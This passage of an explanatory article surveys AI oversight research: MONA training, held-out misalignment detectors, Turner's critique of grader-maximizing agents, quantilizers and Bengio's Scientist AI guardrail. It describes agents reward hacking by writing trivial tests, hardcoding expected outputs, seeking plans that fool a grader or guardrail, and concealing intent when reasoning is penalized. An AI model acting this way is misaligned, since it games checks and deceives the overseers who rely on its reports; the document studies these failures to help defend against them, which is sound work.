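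One of the team's experiments used a two-step coding task. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program and earned a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed. It could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. The table uses invented rewards to show how this might earn the agent more reward.

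| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total that ordinary training uses for step 1 | Total that MONA uses for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write overly simple tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, without anyone having to detect the cheating.

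MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, for example, the agent could write a program that contains the expected output for each test. The agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

The other drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In January 2025, the team thought this drawback too serious to justify using MONA on the AI systems of the time and recommended it for much more capable ones.

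Approval also has to be independent of the action's real outcome. The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In another of the team's tests, a frozen model finished the task and the scored result served as approval, and the reward hacking returned.

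*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. Camera Dropbox is a grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication.

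With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent also never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably learned very little and may not have learned how to cheat. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Keeping a second judge out of training

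Developers can also keep one judge out of training and use it only to test the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a calculation to show how this differs from training on the judge's verdicts. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

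If the developer trained 1,000 models and tested them only at the end, 90 of the 100 aligned models would pass, along with 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passed would therefore have a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer would have to train five or six models to get one that passed. If the developer instead penalized failing the test during training, the misaligned models would probably learn to pass it, and the chance would stay near 10%. According to the post, the 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgment about how training would go.

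A second held-out test that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would raise the 50% to 90%. Testing helps much less if only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others. A model that passes then has a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that training ideas probably tend to succeed or fail together. If none of them worked, a developer who tried ten would still have a 65% chance of getting a model that passed. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some signals are more useful in training than held out, but that how well developers can measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training.

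Studying the training record more closely can't replace outside evidence. Moya and colleagues proved this by comparing two situations in which the same judge gives the same verdicts. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The records look the same, so no monitor that relies on them can distinguish the two situations. The solution is an audit, in which someone checks whether some of the accepted answers are right. When the team fed audit results back into training, accepted errors fell and right answers increased. But the audits were then part of the training signal, so they were no longer an independent check.

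Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation. Because consulting three strong models is expensive, they also looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. They gave the model the grading criteria and had it write answers, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria. This measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The training judge's score could not be used this way because it kept rising until about the end of each run.

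OpenAI uses different judges for training and for the code reviewer it ships, because the two jobs need different designs. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a training judge can raise more false alarms and use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what a developer wanted. The shipped reviewer has to work with unclear requirements. They warn that a single judge could fail at both jobs. For example, if Codex learned to satisfy it too well, Codex might write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users. Using separate judges also means that Codex doesn't train directly on the shipped reviewer's verdicts, although both judges can still miss the same problems.

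Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they warn that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can teach it to conceal its intent.

### How test results leak into training

A held-out judge can still influence training through the developers. FAR AI's post gives the example of a team that uses a judge's results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. The team keeps the versions that pass the judge, although the verdicts don't update the model directly. Researchers often overfit to a test set in the same way, by trying many ideas and keeping whatever scores best.

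Suppose a team trains ten equally good models that each answer 70% of questions correctly, and tests each on 500 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the best of the ten scores about 73% on average. With 100 models, the best scores about 75%. This is the winner's curse again, and it happens even if the team never looks at the questions.

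The leak gets worse if each result shapes the next attempt, because the team can gradually learn what the judge rewards. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this can happen without changing a model's parameters. A revised prompt or a new selection setting can also preserve a trick that worked on the judge.

One defense is to reveal less. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a rule for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many models to the same hidden test. The organizer reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Suppose the lowest error rate so far is 20% and the margin is 1 percentage point. The organizer would report 20% for a model with an error rate of 19.5%, but would report the actual rate for a model at 18.5%. Contestants therefore can't learn about the test by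 making tiny changes and watching the score move.

The rule may also explain why overfitting to a shared test is sometimes mild. If researchers only check whether their latest model is clearly better than the best one so far, they are already following something like it. But the margin may have to be large. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a guarantee for a margin of

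(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test examples. For 100 submissions and 10,000 examples, that is about 11 percentage points, and most improvements are smaller than that.

A team can also set aside a final test that nobody uses until the model is ready for release. If the model fails and the team revises it in response, the team needs a new final test.

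## Planners that seek the highest grade

Training on a judge's verdicts can give a model habits that score well without making high scores its goal. Alignment researchers have also debated agents that do have this goal and search for the action or plan that a judge, usually called a grader, would rate highest. The arguments rely mostly on thought experiments, but they bear on how far designers can trust a judge when a very capable proposer is looking for its mistakes.

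### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed an early version in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also estimate what Hugh would say if he had assistants, powerful computers or much more time.

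Arthur doesn't pursue outcomes directly. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if other moves are better. Christiano accepted this limit because mistakes should do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the problem from its users, but if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would only do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice. (MONA applies a similar idea to training.)

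Hugh's ratings have to reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

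Christiano also saw that Hugh might overrate some actions because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find those actions. He proposed making Arthur's thinking approval-directed too. Arthur then wouldn't look for actions that fool Hugh, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent without giving it goals internally.

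### Turner's argument against seeking high grades

In 2022 Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that designs like this are doomed if the agent is intelligent enough and has many possible plans. In his main example, people want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. The agent proposes plans, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each would produce. The argument has four steps:

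1. Any grader that people know how to build will greatly overrate some plans. For example, a plan might manipulate a human grader or exploit an error in a computer model.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10^20 plans of 20 steps. If the grader badly overrated only one in a trillion, that would still be 100 million plans.
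3. A strong search for the highest grade will find these plans, because they outscore the honest ones. This is an extreme form of the winner's curse.
4. The agent therefore works to fool the grader while the grader works to resist, so two parts of the same system work against each other. Turner quotes a comparison with a toaster that contains a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

Turner doubted that a better grader would help. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent than the agent. In his view, the verification gap disappears once the proposer knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. He expected the problem to be mild if the agent had only a few possible actions, but not if an action could be, say, three paragraphs of text.

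### Valuing an outcome or a high evaluation of it

Turner's alternative is an agent that values the outcome itself. He explains the difference with the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One child values working hard, while another values doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. At first they behave the same way. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became far more intelligent, he might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard would get a higher rating than any amount of work.

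The first child also evaluates plans, and may think of three ways to study and choose the one that seems best. But if he realized that a plan only looked like hard work, he would drop it, while the second child would have no reason to. When an agent values the grade instead of the outcome, it benefits from exploiting errors in its own judgment rather than correcting them.

Turner's argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, so it doesn't rule out using a grader during training. A model that earned high grades in training may end up valuing something other than high grades. The argument also doesn't depend on the agent tampering with the grader, which could be hypothetical. For example, the agent could be looking for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly after thinking about them for a while.

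### Would a direct goal be any safer?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that giving an agent a direct goal carries much the same risk. Any useful AI has to choose plans that are strongly selected for something, and that something may be slightly wrong. The mother might accidentally raise a child who values difficult challenges, enrolls in increasingly hard courses, and gets increasingly bad grades. Likewise, a developer who mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI for producing the picture and teach it to value pictures.

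Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. If one person loved pink diamonds and another loved white ones, he would expect both to make diamonds even if they became superintelligent. But a single badly overrated plan can ruin a design that seeks the highest grade. Shah thought this contrast was too strong, because a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining mistakes. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Shah expected most AI systems in the near future to have direct goals anyway, but thought developers would still need good oversight to instill the right ones.

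Another commenter pointed out that searching for high-scoring plans may be very useful, and that if it is, somebody has to find a way to do it safely unless people can agree to avoid it. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, added that an AI that didn't search for the best plan might lose to a competitor that did. Turner replied that searching every plan wastes computing power, partly on plans that only fool the searcher. He said he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is coming up with good ones.

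Dai also doubted that direct values protect well enough. People have them, yet they fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies, including ideas they came up with themselves while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does, and could go wrong as often. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and said he now thought such ideas were more common than he had before. But he pointed out that most of Dai's examples involve somebody trying to persuade others, and argued that an agent with direct values would at least try not to fool itself.

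Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, ignore signs that a plan is suspicious, and face a vast number of possible plans. Byrnes also argued that a direct goal hides the conflict without resolving it. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find a plan that it considers a clever way to make diamonds but the programmer considers an exploit. After the two talked, Turner clarified that he was criticizing agents that mainly or only maximize the grade, not all planning that involves a grader.

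That clarification settled part of the disagreement, but people still dispute whether it is easier to instill a good enough goal than to build a good enough grader. The attack on KataGo supports Turner's doubts about graders, since a much weaker player found errors in KataGo's judgment that even a very long search didn't correct. But that player needed a great deal of training, so limiting how hard a proposer can search might help.

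### Quantilizers limit the search

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed one such limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades a human trader might make. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the relative probabilities they had in the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1%.

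Ruling out the other 99% makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. In general, no action *a* becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

new probability of *a* ≤ (base probability of *a*) / *q*

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action, which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / *q*

Suppose one in a million of the human trader's trades would cause a crash. Even if all of those trades score in the top 1%, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 10,000 choices on average. If the highest-scoring trade were one of them, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring trade would cause a crash every time.

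To use this bound, designers need only a base distribution whose expected cost is acceptably low. They don't have to know which actions are dangerous or assume that the judge's errors are independent of true value. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's further result that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of all methods that make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

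Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no action more than n times as likely. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages 2.67. The table shows how *q* affects the stock market example.

| *q* | Highest possible chance of a crash per trade | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) |
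|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 1 million | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 4.95 |

Going from *q* = 0.01 to one in a million less than doubles the average score but allows 10,000 times as much risk. Mild selection therefore provides much of the benefit. (Soft best-of-n is another way to weaken selection.)

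The bound covers only a single choice. Over 1,000 trades, a 1-in-10,000 risk per trade adds up to about a 10% chance of at least one crash, compared with 0.1% for the human trader. Designers could instead quantilize once over a plan for all 1,000 trades, which would limit the risk to 100 times the trader's, but the agent could then improve each trade only a little.

The same limit applies to successful plans. If only one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing such a plan. Turner also asked where a suitable base distribution and *q* would come from. If the base consisted of random plans instead of human ones, the few that seemed to produce many diamonds might mostly be dangerous, or might only fool the grader.

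### Scientist AI: a judge without goals

Designers could try to build a more trustworthy judge instead of limiting the proposer's search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' dangerous actions. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. The immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

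An ordinary language model learns to continue text the way people would, so it may also pick up their goals and biases. Scientist AI's predictor instead learns from data that separates claims from facts. If an organization's web page says that the Earth is flat, the data includes the true statement that the organization made this claim. The predictor can then estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the predictor should be well calibrated, so that statements it assigns a 10% probability turn out to be true about 10% of the time.

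*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The 2025 design would check such a proposal in three steps:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. For example, "don't disrupt the service" might forbid any outage or only one that customers notice.
2. It estimates the probability that the patch would violate at least one of them.
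3. It blocks the patch if that probability is above a threshold.

A simpler AI with narrower limits could then take over, much like the backup controller in a Simplex design.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action if

log-odds of harm if it acts − log-odds of harm if it doesn't ≥ *α*

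where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table shows some invented cases with *α* = 1.

| Chance of harm without the action | Chance of harm with it | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 | Block |
| 20% | 30% | 0.54 | Allow |

The rule is strict about rare disasters, but it would allow the last action, which adds far more risk than the second. Designers might therefore also want to limit the increase in the probability itself.

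### Why the predictor shouldn't develop goals

An agent might learn to influence the world because doing so earned it rewards. Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove this incentive. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Training also favors short explanations. In the 2025 proposal, a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without one.

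Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder problem. If a trusted predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, that may come true too. Either forecast would be accurate, so whatever chooses between them influences what happens. The 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 version, separate code that people can audit chooses between the forecasts, for example by preferring the less harmful one.

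The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind its own guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

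The proof is short, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward those mistakes, but they haven't measured either number. KataGo is a reason for caution, because it consistently misjudged loops even though nothing in its training rewarded this mistake.

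### What could still get past the guardrail

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested simple guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose between actions, some of which could kill it. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many deaths when it blocked only actions with more than a 10% risk, because small risks add up over many actions.

A more cautious guardrail used the highest risk predicted by any theory that remained plausible. Its safety depended strongly on how many theories it included. With too few, it often overestimated risks overall but usually underestimated them for the actions that matter most, those with a 50% chance of harm.

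The agent may also look for the guardrail's mistakes, which is Turner's problem again. Even if the predictor has no goals, the agent it checks does, and because the agent can act only with approval, it has a reason to find dangerous actions that look safe. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that more research was needed to establish whether the guardrail would be safe with agents that hide their goals. The 2026 proof doesn't cover inputs designed to fool the predictor.

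People also have to define harm. The 2026 paper concedes that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The authors hope that an imperfect definition is good enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and the predictor doesn't pursue it as a goal.

Many small steps could also add up to a large risk. A guardrail with *α* = 0.1 would allow 100 actions that each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.09. If these increases added up, they would raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to about 0.8%. The proof limits the total risk over time, but it doesn't show that checking each action separately keeps the total low. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget that each action partly uses up, but leave the details to later work.

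The predictor might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. To reduce this risk, Scientist AI separates proposal from judgment internally. LawZero describes the two parts as a creative generator and a neutral estimator. The generator suggests explanations in ordinary language, and the estimator assigns a probability to each statement in them, so people can inspect the reasoning. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still have beliefs that it can't express in words.

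The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into separate claims and facts but doesn't provide a finished method. The 2025 plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term. These would be less reliable, and because they learned by imitating people, they could have some of the hidden goals that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.
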